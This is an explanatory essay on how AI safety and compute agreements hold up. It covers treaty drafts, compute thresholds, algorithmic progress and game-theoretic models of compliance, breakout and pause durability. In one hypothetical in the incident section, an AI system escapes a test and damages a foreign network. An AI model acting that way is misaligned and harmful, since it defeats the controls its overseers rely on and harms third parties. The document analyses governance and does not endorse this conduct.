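# How AI safety and compute agreements hold up after incidents and under pressure to reopen their terms

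## What these agreements are and what it means for one to last

In agreements on AI safety and computing power, companies or governments accept limits on how they build, test or supply advanced AI systems, generally on the understanding that their rivals will do the same. They are recent. The launch of ChatGPT in 2022 prompted summits in Britain, South Korea and France, government AI safety institutes in several countries, and rules for general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed the next steps researchers had proposed since 2023 in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Many of those researchers thought the first measures were too weak because they relied so heavily on voluntary commitments or broad principles.

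After an agreement is signed, the parties' interests shift, the technology improves, and sooner or later there is an incident. An incident occurs when an AI system causes harm or acts outside its authorised limits, or when someone catches a party evading a rule. Any of these changes or incidents can lead a party to demand reopening, which means renegotiating terms that everyone has already accepted. An agreement's durability is how long it keeps constraining its parties under these pressures, which can be much shorter than the time it is formally in force.

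### Four kinds of arrangement

The loosest arrangement is a joint pledge by companies. On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it provides for internal controls, internal and external checks on those controls, and oversight by a board committee. Most of the signatories are frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. A pledge covers only those who sign it, and Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reported that Microsoft's chief executive attended the same White House meeting but did not sign.

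Governments can reach understandings that fall short of a treaty. In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, in separate texts that differ slightly. In the versions that *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces, the United States put the next exchange "by November" and China put it "in November". Some understandings have no written text. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this.

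Deals over chips and computing capacity are commercial contracts that also involve a government. The US restricts China's access to high-end chips but has allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 processors there under licence, according to VOA. Such a sale involves a seller, a buyer and a licensing authority, and the seller and buyer cannot guarantee the authority's permission in their contract.

Treaties that would cap the computing power used to train AI exist only as drafts. A detailed draft appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley. The paper contains the articles in treaty language, a commentary on each, and a list of precedents from arms control. Scher and colleagues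 concede that the political will to adopt the treaty does not yet exist.

### Why compute is a common object of agreement

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI systems. The usual measure of a training run's size is the total number of arithmetic steps it takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

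Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. FLOP are easier to predict because the total can be calculated from the number of chips, their speed and the running time. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at half their theoretical speed, need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. An inspector who has counted the chips in a building can therefore roughly estimate what their owner could have trained there.

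The other attraction of regulating compute is that a few companies dominate the supply of AI chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips they use. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that the process requires, and two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, another key component. China has an emerging supply chain of its own, but a regulator who watched a handful of factories would still see most new AI chips. Existing chips are harder to find. Scher and colleagues estimate that a site with 100,000 chips is difficult to hide, while one with fewer than 100 may be difficult to detect.

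Compute is also somewhat related to danger. Larger training runs tend to produce more capable models, as empirical "scaling laws" describe, and greater capability can bring greater risk. The EU's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP pose systemic risk, and President Biden's executive order on AI required developers to report training runs above 10^26. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25. This spread of four orders of magnitude suggests that nobody knows how much training compute makes a model dangerous, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty about their own threshold.

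### Why a cap measures risk only indirectly

A cap on FLOP limits compute, but algorithms keep improving. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out two ways to measure that improvement, and each corresponds to a way a cap can fail. The first measures how quickly the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. As it falls, clusters too small for anyone to monitor become large enough to matter. The second measures how much more capability developers can get from a given amount of compute. As that increases, training runs that stay under the cap produce stronger models.

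Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, a run of *C* FLOP *t* years after signing can achieve what would have taken *C* × *g*^*t* FLOP with the methods available at signing. If the parties set their cap a hundred times below the level they fear, the margin lasts ln 100 / ln *g* years, which is a little over four years at the low estimate and under fourteen months at the high one. Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute about sevenfold on its own, equivalent to roughly two years of progress at the threefold rate.

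A serious objection to this arithmetic is that much of what looks like steady invention may be a by-product of growing compute budgets, so a cap that stopped the budgets growing would slow the measured progress too. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 per cent of the extrapolated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes: the move from an older type of network, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a later rebalancing of model size against training data. The size of both gains depends on the scale of the run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme version, in which capabilities eventually stagnate if compute stops growing, however good the algorithms become. But the same paper allows that researchers under a long-lasting constraint might learn to make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some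 extent. The field has never worked under a binding international cap, and a treaty's drafters would be rash to assume that the threefold trend would stop under one.

Training compute is also a poor guide to what a model can do once it is in use. Developers can improve a finished model with further training, or let it run for longer on each problem. Barnett points out that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train and only a few to run. A training cap does little to limit a dangerous model built before the cap takes effect.

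### What the two draft treaties would restrict

The MIRI draft restricts research as well as hardware to address the problem of improving algorithms. States would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission.

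Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state would bring every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025) into declared facilities. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models, while monitors checked that they were not training prohibited ones. An international technical body would coordinate the tracking of new chips from the factory to the data centre, and members would by default refuse to sell AI chips to states outside the agreement. The research restrictions would cover more efficient ways of training general-purpose models, methods for spreading a training run across scattered sites, and the design of better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or robotics, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general capabilities.

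An Executive Council would oversee the agreement. At first its only members would be the United States and China, each with a veto. The agreement is meant to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which its drafters think could take decades. They also worry about breakout, a secret or sudden advance by one party beyond the agreed limits. Chip factories last longer than the chips they make, so a state could join, build up its manufacturing and then leave. The draft therefore requires the Council's consent for transfers of chipmaking equipment and lets the Council limit annual production of AI chips.

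The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues proposed in March 2025, also starts from a compute threshold, but a developer who crosses it would face audits rather than a ban. The proposal gives no figure for the threshold. National AI safety institutes would set it, revise it and decide how to calculate it. Institutes or other public bodies would examine models during development, and if the institutes found the risk unacceptable, the states would have to pause the work. Accredited private auditors could check a developer's security and management, and cloud providers would report how much compute their customers used. The treaty would not restrict research on algorithms. Governments would find it easier to sign than the MIRI draft, and it would adapt more readily to new methods. But it would depend heavily on evaluations, which Scholefield and colleagues describe as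 an immature science, and on national institutes being willing to halt projects that their own governments may badly want. The MIRI draft would rely less on evaluations, but it would forbid many models that would have turned out harmless.

### Five ways the terms can change

Both drafts would have to survive changes of several sorts, and it helps to keep them apart, because they call for different protections.

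A party breaches an agreement when it breaks a term that still binds it. For example, North Korea breached the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty by producing undeclared plutonium, which led the International Atomic Energy Agency to seek a special inspection. A party withdraws when it openly leaves an agreement, usually after a period of notice. Unlike a breach, withdrawal ends the party's obligations. North Korea is an example of this too, since Scher and colleagues count it among the treaty's former members that went on to acquire nuclear weapons.

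A term lapses when its end date arrives and nobody renews it. The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ruled this out in 1995 by extending the treaty indefinitely. In an agreed amendment, the parties change the terms together. One proposal in Scholefield and colleagues' review would have states meet in Geneva at least once a year to reconsider the compute threshold. Companies can do something similar informally. On 3 December 2026, the signatories of the White House Accord settled dates for some of their commitments with administration officials, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

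Reinterpretation changes what a party takes the text to mean without changing the text. Compute caps are open to this because, as Scholefield and colleagues note, researchers disagree about whether a threshold should count only a model's initial training or also later training and use. A government that moved from the broad count to the narrow one would in effect raise the cap. The MIRI drafters prevent one such reinterpretation by specifying how to count operations at different levels of numerical precision, always taking the higher figure. They deliberately leave room for interpretation elsewhere, giving a technical division the power to clarify which research the agreement restricts.

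An agreement can also stop working without any of these five things happening. Suppose two states adopt the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP and its limit of 16 unmonitored H100s but do not restrict research, and algorithms keep improving threefold each year. On signing day, an unmonitored cluster would need two years to complete a run at the cap. A year later, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about eight months, and a year after that in under three. By the third anniversary, a laboratory training at the cap under full inspection would have models that would have taken 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP at the start, nine times the compute behind DeepSeek-V3. Inspectors would find every run within the limit and the treaty would still be in force, but it would no longer keep anyone from building the models the two states had signed it to prevent.

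Rigid terms break when the facts change, so the obvious remedy is to give someone the power to move the cap. The central difficulty is that the same power could be used to loosen it. Suppose a state has declared its chips and given up its largest training runs. If its rival can then get the limit raised, or an exception written in, each time it has a grievance or an incident to point to, the state gains nothing from those early concessions, and a careful government will see this before it signs. Scher and colleagues try to address this by letting the head of the technical body alter the thresholds at once where delay would pose a security risk, but only for thirty days, after which the change needs the Council's approval. China and the United States each have a veto, so neither can loosen the cap alone, but either can also block a tighter one. An emergency reduction in response to a new training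 method would therefore expire after a month unless both agreed to keep it.

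## Why parties keep an agreement or break it

A state that has given up its largest training runs cannot rely on a court to hold its rival to the same terms. It can go to the International Court of Justice, but the Court cannot make a government defend itself there or accept a penalty if it loses. International agreements therefore have to be self-enforcing, as the economist Scott Barrett argued for environmental treaties in a 1995 book for the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency. Each party must keep finding it better to comply than to break the agreement, given how the others will respond.

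Economists also use "self-enforcing" more narrowly. McEvoy and Stranlund (2006) point out in *Enforcing ‘Self-Enforcing’ International Environmental Agreements* that most work on environmental treaties uses it to mean that membership is stable, and leaves out whether members do what they promised. AI agreements have to deal with both states that refuse to sign and signatories that cheat.

### The condition for cooperation

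The usual starting point is the prisoners' dilemma. Suppose two states agree to keep their training runs under a cap. Each would gain by secretly exceeding it, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual restraint to a race. If they faced this choice only once, both would exceed the cap. When they face it repeatedly, cheating in one round can leave a state worse off in later rounds. The simplest strategy for achieving this is what game theorists call "grim", in which a state complies until somebody cheats and then never complies again.

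Four quantities determine whether the threat works:

- *T* is what a party gets in a round when it defects and the other complies.
- *C* is what each party gets in a round when both comply.
- *R* is what each party gets in a round at the reversion point, the situation they fall back to once the agreement has collapsed.
- δ, the discount factor, is the value today of one unit of benefit in the next round. It lies between 0 and 1, and it is lower if a party is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round.

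In a dilemma, *T* is larger than *C* and *C* is larger than *R*. Complying for ever is worth *C* + δ*C* + δ²*C* and so on, which adds up to *C*/(1 − δ). Defecting now brings *T* once and *R* in every later round, which adds up to *T* + δ*R*/(1 − δ). A party therefore complies if

*C*/(1 − δ) ≥ *T* + δ*R*/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ (*T* − *C*)/(*T* − *R*).

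The fraction divides the one-round gain from cheating by that gain plus what the cheater loses in each later round. Barrett uses the same condition in the FAO book, and in his main example the threshold is one half regardless of how many countries take part.

If *T* = 5, *C* = 3 and *R* = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. For a state with a discount factor of 0.6, complying is worth 3/0.4 = 7.5 and defecting is worth 5 + 0.6/0.4 = 6.5, so the state keeps the agreement.

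### How an incident can break an agreement without changing it

Suppose an AI system escapes from a test and does serious damage to a foreign network. Officials in one of the two governments conclude that such systems would make better weapons than they had thought, and they raise their estimate of the value of a round of secret training to 7. The threshold discount factor rises to (7 − 3)/(7 − 1), or about 0.67. For a state with a discount factor of 0.6, complying is still worth 7.5, but defecting is now worth 8.5. The agreement fails even though its terms, the quality of inspections and the government's patience have not changed.

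The officials may defect even if they are wrong. They may do so even if they expect the opportunity to last only one round, because one round at the higher value is enough to make defecting look worthwhile. If the other government guesses what they are thinking, it has a reason to defect first.

An incident can also strengthen an agreement. If the same accident persuades both governments that an unrestrained race would be worse than they had assumed, *R* falls. With *T* at 7 and *R* at −1, the threshold returns to its starting value of 4/8. The effect depends largely on whether governments take an accident as evidence of the technology's power or of its danger, and two governments can easily disagree about that.

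Faster detection lowers the risk too. A round is the time a party can cheat before the other finds out and responds. If a state's discount factor is 0.8 a year and its rival would catch it within a year, the figure to compare with the threshold is 0.8. If detection takes three years, the figure is 0.8³, or about 0.51, which is just above the original threshold but below the one after the incident.

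### Why stable coalitions can be very small

Most AI agreements would need more than two parties. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, concluded that when many countries share a resource, self-enforcing environmental treaties can achieve little more than the countries would without cooperating. He reached this result with two models, one of which covers which countries would join.

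Its assumptions are strict. All countries are identical. Each benefits in proportion to the total amount of pollution that everyone cleans up, and pays a cost that rises with the square of its own contribution. Members of the treaty choose their contributions to maximise their joint benefit, while each outsider looks after itself. Any country can join or leave, and the only penalty for leaving is that the remaining members clean up less. A treaty is stable when no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. Barrett's example in the FAO book has ten countries:

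| Members | Net benefit to each member | Net benefit to each outsider | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

A third country gets 4,600 whether it joins or stays out, and Barrett assumes that it joins. A fourth would get 5,600 if it joined and 6,200 if it didn't, so it stays out. The stable treaty has three members and achieves about 12 per cent of the gain from full cooperation.

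The number three depends on this particular set of costs and benefits. When Barrett tried others, the number of countries in a stable treaty ranged from none to all of them. Under all of them, though, large treaties were stable only when they added little to what countries would have done anyway. In a large group, one departure hurts the others only slightly, so they have little reason to respond strongly, and there is little to deter a country from leaving.

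Unlike the countries in Barrett's model, those involved in AI are far from identical. The chip supply is so concentrated that an agreement between two or three governments might cover most of the world's compute. The small number of signatories in Barrett's results would then be less of an obstacle for AI than for the climate.

### Trade measures and side payments

In the basic model, members can punish an outsider only by cleaning up less themselves. Trade is a benefit they can withhold from outsiders alone. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, bans trade in those substances between members and non-members. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, credits this threat with deterring free-riding and helping to enforce compliance. *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* adds world markets in fuel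 and consumer goods to the standard model and finds that even ordinary trade may allow stable coalitions significantly larger than three members, though a larger coalition is useful only if total emissions fall further.

The Montreal Protocol also has a fund that compensates developing countries for the extra cost of complying. The trade ban and the fund may not explain all of the treaty's success, because the United States had good reason to act even without a treaty. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* cites a 1988 estimate by the US Environmental Protection Agency that taking part would bring the United States benefits of $3,575 billion at a cost of $21 billion. Carrying out the same measures alone would still have brought it $1,373 billion. The trade ban and the fund were meant to bring in poorer countries and to stop production moving to states outside the treaty.

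Side payments mattered more in the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty, which the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain (on Canada's behalf) signed in 1911. Hunting at sea had nearly wiped out the seals. Canada and Japan agreed to stop hunting at sea, and in return the United States and Russia, where the seals breed, gave them a share of each year's pelts. The 1957 version of the treaty set that share at 15 per cent. If a party broke the ban and the four could not agree on a remedy, any of them could give notice, and the whole treaty would end nine months later.

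### Punishments that everyone would rather cancel

All four fur-seal states would have lost if the treaty had ended. Barrett regards this as a strength, because a party that fears collapse will comply. But when carrying out a threat would hurt everyone, everyone would prefer not to do it. The grim strategy, which ends cooperation permanently after one violation, has the same defect. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argue that the parties can talk after somebody has cheated. If cooperation was worth having before, it still is, so they are likely to overlook the offence and carry on, and a party that expects this has little to fear from cheating.

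They therefore ask more of an agreement. It should never direct the parties into a situation when another situation that the same agreement provides for would be better for all of them. An agreement that passes this test is "weakly renegotiation-proof". (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon later found a faulty step in one of the proofs, which they repaired in *A note on “Renegotiation in repeated games* (2019) with slightly more demanding conditions.)

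Two parties can pass the test if the punishment hurts only the one that cheated. In Farrell and Maskin's example, each player gets 2 a round when both cooperate. After one cheats, it has to cooperate for a time while the other defects. The injured player gets 3 a round during the punishment, so it has no reason to end the punishment early. The cheater gets −1 a round, but accepts this because mutual cooperation resumes afterward.

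As the number of parties grows, those injured by a defection are more likely to prefer forgiving it to punishing it. Barrett shows this with a game in which a country that defects gets *b* for every country that cooperates, and a country that cooperates gets *d* for every cooperator, itself included, minus a cost *c*. Suppose *b* and *d* are both 3 and *c* is 4. With two countries, the injured one gets 3 if it punishes the cheat by defecting while the cheat cooperates to make amends, and 2 if it forgives at once, so it punishes. With three countries, each injured party still gets 3 by punishing but would get 9 − 4 = 5 by forgiving, so they forgive and the threat of punishment isn't credible. In general, full cooperation survives only if the number of countries is no more than (*b* + *c*)/*d*.

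That limit can be high. If *b* and *d* are 1 and *c* is 149, 150 countries can all cooperate. But each gives up 149 to receive 150, so the agreement is worth almost nothing to them. The countries in the earlier example have much more to gain, but no more than two of them can sustain full cooperation. Barrett finds the same inverse relation between the potential gains and the number of countries that cooperate when he assumes that every signatory keeps its word, because countries can still decline to sign. He concludes that free-riding limits cooperation more than cheating does.

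Readiness to renegotiate can therefore weaken an agreement before anyone has broken it. Suppose an AI treaty's only sanction is that the whole treaty ends if a state trains a model above the cap. After a modest violation, both governments would rather repair the treaty than start a race, so each can get away with modest violations. A better sanction would leave the injured state no worse off while it lasted, for instance by making the violator surrender chips or pay for extra inspections. Barrett's model probably overstates how easily governments forgive, since it assumes they can strike a new bargain immediately and without difficulty. Real governments have legislatures and angry voters that can slow forgiveness, which makes a threat more believable.

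### A stability test for AI agreements

The most explicit attempt to apply this kind of reasoning to AI comes from Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They propose a secure processor on each AI chip that could prove to outsiders what the chip had been doing, or refuse to run prohibited work. Their model has two states or blocs that either keep an agreement or race. They give cooperation a value of 1 and give both losing the race and a catastrophe a value of 0. Neither side gains by defecting as long as

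*U*(*W*) × (1 − *P*(doom)) × *P*(*W* | *D*) < 1.

*U*(*W*) is the value of winning the race compared with keeping the agreement, *P*(doom) is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe for both sides, and *P*(*W* | *D*) is the chance that the first party to defect wins. There is no discount factor because the parties do not play repeated rounds. The prospect of a race that it might lose, or that might destroy both sides, deters a party from defecting.

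Aarne and Petrie assume that winning is worth at most 1.5 times as much as cooperation and that a race carries at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. Defecting is then better than cooperating only if the defector's chance of winning is above 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or about 74 per cent. They think monitoring through the chips could plausibly expose a violation before anyone's chance of winning got that high. They draw their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median answer was at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They argue that the chance would be higher without coordination.

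The weak point is the value of winning, which Aarne and Petrie set at 1.5 as a compromise. A state that only wants to keep what it has would put the figure near 1, but one that values extra territory and resources in proportion to their size might put it anywhere from 2 to 10. At 2, with the same risk of catastrophe, the defector needs only a 56 per cent chance of winning. Above about 2.2, defection is worthwhile even with a 50 per cent chance of winning, so instant detection would not save the agreement. The assumption that losing is as bad as catastrophe also makes the agreement look more stable, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. If a state would value defeat at 0.3 rather than 0, the threshold drops from 74 per cent to about 68.

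In this model too, an incident can strengthen or weaken the agreement. If it convinces a government that a race carries a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 10, that government needs an 83 per cent chance of winning for defection to be worthwhile. If it mainly shows the government how much it could do with the technology, the value of winning rises and the threshold falls. The inequality has to hold for each side by its own estimates, so whether the agreement lasts depends on the government that is less worried about the danger.

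An agreement could use the chips either to let each state verify what the others were doing or to enforce common, locked rules that no state could change alone. Aarne and Petrie conclude that verification would probably be more stable. A state that discovers its rival cheating under a verification agreement can drop its own restraint immediately. Under locked rules, a state that had secretly found a way round them would be racing a rival whose chips still could not run the restricted work. The drawback of verification is that both sides keep large stocks of unrestricted chips, so a very fast race could start if the agreement collapsed.

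Their model assumes that any detected violation ends the agreement. They think an agreement could in practice recover from a violation that gave the offender little lead, particularly if the offender accepted more intrusive inspections for a time. But after inspectors find one secret data centre, the other side will wonder how many more there are. If the leading state has little to gain from an equal agreement, the state behind it can also offer side payments, which are concessions that make cooperation worth more to the leader.

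### States that stay outside

Critics of a halt often argue that states outside the agreement would undo it, a problem that a two-player model leaves out. MIRI accepts much of this argument in a post defending its draft treaty. Cautious states would slow down while less cautious ones continued, and one reckless project could cancel the benefit of everyone else's restraint. Governments that foresee this may refuse to join. Outsiders would also be expensive to monitor, could host secret projects for members, and could attract some of the few researchers able to advance the most capable systems. Their AI companies would have lower costs, which would give companies in member states a reason to lobby against the treaty.

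MIRI's main reply is that outsiders would not have the chips. A coalition of the United States, China and their close allies would control the supply, and the chips already in other countries would wear out or become obsolete. The coalition would offer members supervised access to its computing clusters for useful applications. It would refuse to sell chips to outsiders and ban imports of their AI services. Members could not fund, equip or provide training for prohibited research anywhere. If a state still moved towards superintelligence, the response would escalate from sanctions to cyber operations and then to seizing or disabling hardware, even if the state had used its right to withdraw or had never joined.

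Some of these measures do well on Farrell and Maskin's test. Denying chips to an outsider costs the coalition some sales but keeps a potential rival weak, so members have a lasting reason to continue. Broad sanctions on a large trading partner do less well, because members would be tempted to relax them. MIRI's precedents are mixed. It cites the sanctions on North Korea and the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme as examples of how to treat such states, but North Korea built its weapons anyway. A single project that succeeded despite such measures could defeat the treaty.

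The reply weakens as algorithms improve, although MIRI expects that a state with little compute would need many years to offset the coalition's advantage. It also works only if the states that already have many chips join, and MIRI relies on their dependence on American or Chinese trade to bring them in.

### If one party could win outright

The repeated game deters cheating because a party that cheats faces the consequences in later rounds. Many people who expect AI to confer enormous power object that a state could avoid those consequences if cheating gave it a decisive lead. In their view, the state would get whatever a dominant power gets after the first round, instead of falling back to *R*, and nobody could punish it.

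A chance of lasting dominance weakens the argument more than a large one-off temptation would. Suppose that, in the first example, dominance is worth 10 a round and a failed attempt leads to the usual 1. If cheating has a 10 per cent chance of securing dominance, the cheat's average payoff in later rounds is 1.9, and the discount factor required for cooperation rises from 0.5 to about 0.65. Above a 22 per cent chance, the average exceeds the 3 that cooperation pays, and no discount factor is high enough to sustain cooperation. Patience normally supports cooperation, but it then makes defection more attractive, because a patient state gives more weight to the later rounds in which it might be dominant.

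One answer is that the calculation leaves out the danger of the race. In Aarne and Petrie's model, an agreement can hold even though the winner would secure a dominant position, because trying to win may fail or end in catastrophe for both sides. This argument persuades only governments that believe the race could end in catastrophe.

Parties may also keep an agreement because a race takes many moves. *International cooperation in economic and security affairs* cites 1983 work by R. Harrison Wagner showing that cooperation can arise even in a game played only once, provided the parties have to make an indefinite sequence of moves within it. A state seeking a decisive lead has to gather chips, power them and complete a training run, and its rival can respond at any stage if it sees what is happening. Aarne and Petrie similarly argue that, with nearly continuous verification, a cheater would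 have to finish within hours, which they did not find very plausible in April 2025. If it became plausible, they say, agreements that relied on verification alone would become unstable and dangerous, and locked rules might be safer.

MIRI describes the same threat as a dash for the finish line, and expects other states to sabotage a project that attempted it. But it concedes that if those states had their own chips and doubted that they could stop the project, they might abandon the treaty and join the race. Their decision would depend on the response window, which is the time a compliant state has to respond to a breakout before it loses its position. A state that expects to have months can wait for the inspectors' report, but one that expects to have only days has reason to start its own project in response to a rumour.

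## How growing compute shortens the life of a pause agreement

A state that joins a pause on AI development needs to know how long it would have to respond if another country secretly broke the agreement, and whether it would still have that long a year or two later. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models both questions in the working paper *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026). He finds that the response time shrinks throughout a pause because both countries keep installing chips while their AI models stay the same. In his main example, the agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months.

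Gan offers the model as a test for Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's *AI 2040*, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two countries reach a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 once AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. The group means this as a recommendation, not a prediction. When the plan came out in July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the group's call for a "verified slowdown" by the two countries.

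### Why a halted leader stays ahead for longer than its lead

Gan's model has a leader and a follower. The follower's own research moves it forward by an amount *a* each month. It also learns from the leader, for example by using algorithms the leader discovered or training on the output of the leader's models. Gan calls this diffusion and assumes that it closes a fixed fraction δ of the gap each month. (The δ here is a rate of diffusion and has nothing to do with the discount factor in the previous section.)

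If the leader halts when the gap is *G*₀, the follower at first closes it at a speed of *a* + δ*G*₀ a month. As the gap narrows there is less left to copy, so diffusion fades and the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly through its own research. It draws level after

*T*\* = ln(1 + *u*)/δ months, where *u* = δ*G*₀/*a*.

The ratio *u* compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. The leader's raw lead is *G*₀/(*a* + δ*G*₀), the time the follower would need to catch up if it kept its initial speed.

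Suppose the gap is 100 units, and the follower initially gains 13.2 units a month from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research. Its gains would then slow, so it would close the gap in twelve months rather than the six it would take at the initial speed. Six months after the halt, it would still be about 31 units behind.

Gan chose his inputs to fit a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project's blog post *How to pace the US frontier*, which estimates that the United States leads China by roughly four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. These estimates are the group's judgement. Nobody has measured diffusion directly, and Gan infers it from these estimates. With a 12-month catch-up, diffusion would have supplied 94 per cent of the follower's progress if the lead were four months, and 58 per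 cent if it were eight. In his main version, in which research speeds up as models improve and compute grows, the share is 81 per cent.

A leader that pauses alone has about a year before the follower catches up. If it slows down instead, it can stay ahead indefinitely only by advancing at least as fast as the follower does through its own research.

### Why the window shrinks while both sides comply

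In a mutual pause, both countries stop making their models more capable but continue safety research, so the gap between them stays the same. In Gan's simulations, the chance of a catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race, 27 per cent after a 12-month mutual pause, 7 per cent after 24 months and 2.3 per cent after 36. These figures assume that the first country to reach AI better than the top human experts somehow ends the danger from the other's programme. If it doesn't, the chance of a catastrophe is still 79 per cent after a 24-month pause, because the other country later finishes developing its own AI less safely.

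On the more hopeful assumption, the governments would want a long pause. But compute in Gan's model doubles every six months, whether or not anyone is using it to train stronger models. He assumes that four times the compute makes research only twice as fast, so each country's capacity for research doubles every year. A secret programme that starts late in the pause has the same gap in research to close as one that starts early, but far more computing power. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated on the first day, 8.61 months if it waited a year and 5.74 months if it waited two.

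An inspection system that was good enough at signing can therefore become useless even if it detects secret programmes as quickly as before. If inspectors take ten months to find a secret programme, they will find one that began on the first day two months before it catches up with the leader, but they will find one that began a year later only after it has overtaken the leader. The leader also needs time to restart its own programme, so Gan subtracts that delay from the catch-up time to get the response window.

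### What each side gains from pausing or cheating

To find out when governments would accept such an agreement, Gan values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4. The two countries split control equally if both pause or both race. A catastrophe destroys everything, and its chance is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if only one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Each country then has four possible payoffs:

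- *C*, when both pause, is 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5.
- *T*, for a breakout that the rival fails to answer, is 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2.
- *R*, when both race, is 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0.
- *S*, for a country that waits while its rival advances, is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

Without monitoring, this is a prisoners' dilemma, and both countries end up with 1.0. They play a single round, so the only deterrent to a breakout is the chance that the other side will discover it in time and restart. That threat is credible because a country that discovers a breakout gets 1.0 by racing and only 0.6 by waiting.

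Both countries would do better still, with a payoff of 2.5 each, if they forgave the breakout and returned to the pause. In Farrell and Maskin's analysis, this temptation to forgive weakens punishments. Gan excludes it by assuming that a country cannot stop a secret advance once it has begun, which makes his agreement look more durable than a real one might be.

Monitoring in the model produces findings at random, at an average rate of *m* a month. A breakout escapes notice for a whole window of *w* months with probability e^(−*mw*). If it escapes, the cheat gets *T*, and if it doesn't, the cheat gets *R*. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

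e^(−*mw*) × (*T* − *R*) ≤ *C* − *R*.

Taking logarithms, this means that *m* must be at least ξ/*w*, where

ξ = ln[(*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)] = ln(2.2/1.5) ≈ 0.383.

The number ξ measures how tempting a breakout is compared with cooperation. Halving the window doubles the monitoring the countries need, because the window is in the denominator.

Monitoring also has to be affordable. Each country pays 27*m* for it in advance, and cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than racing. Neither will therefore accept more than 1.5/27, or about 0.0556, findings a month. An agreement is possible when the monitoring that deters a breakout does not exceed that ceiling:

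ξ/*w* ≤ (*C* − *R*)/27.

The condition holds as long as the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. Gan gives these results for a 36-month pause in which the leader can restart immediately:

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Value of cooperating after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
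| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

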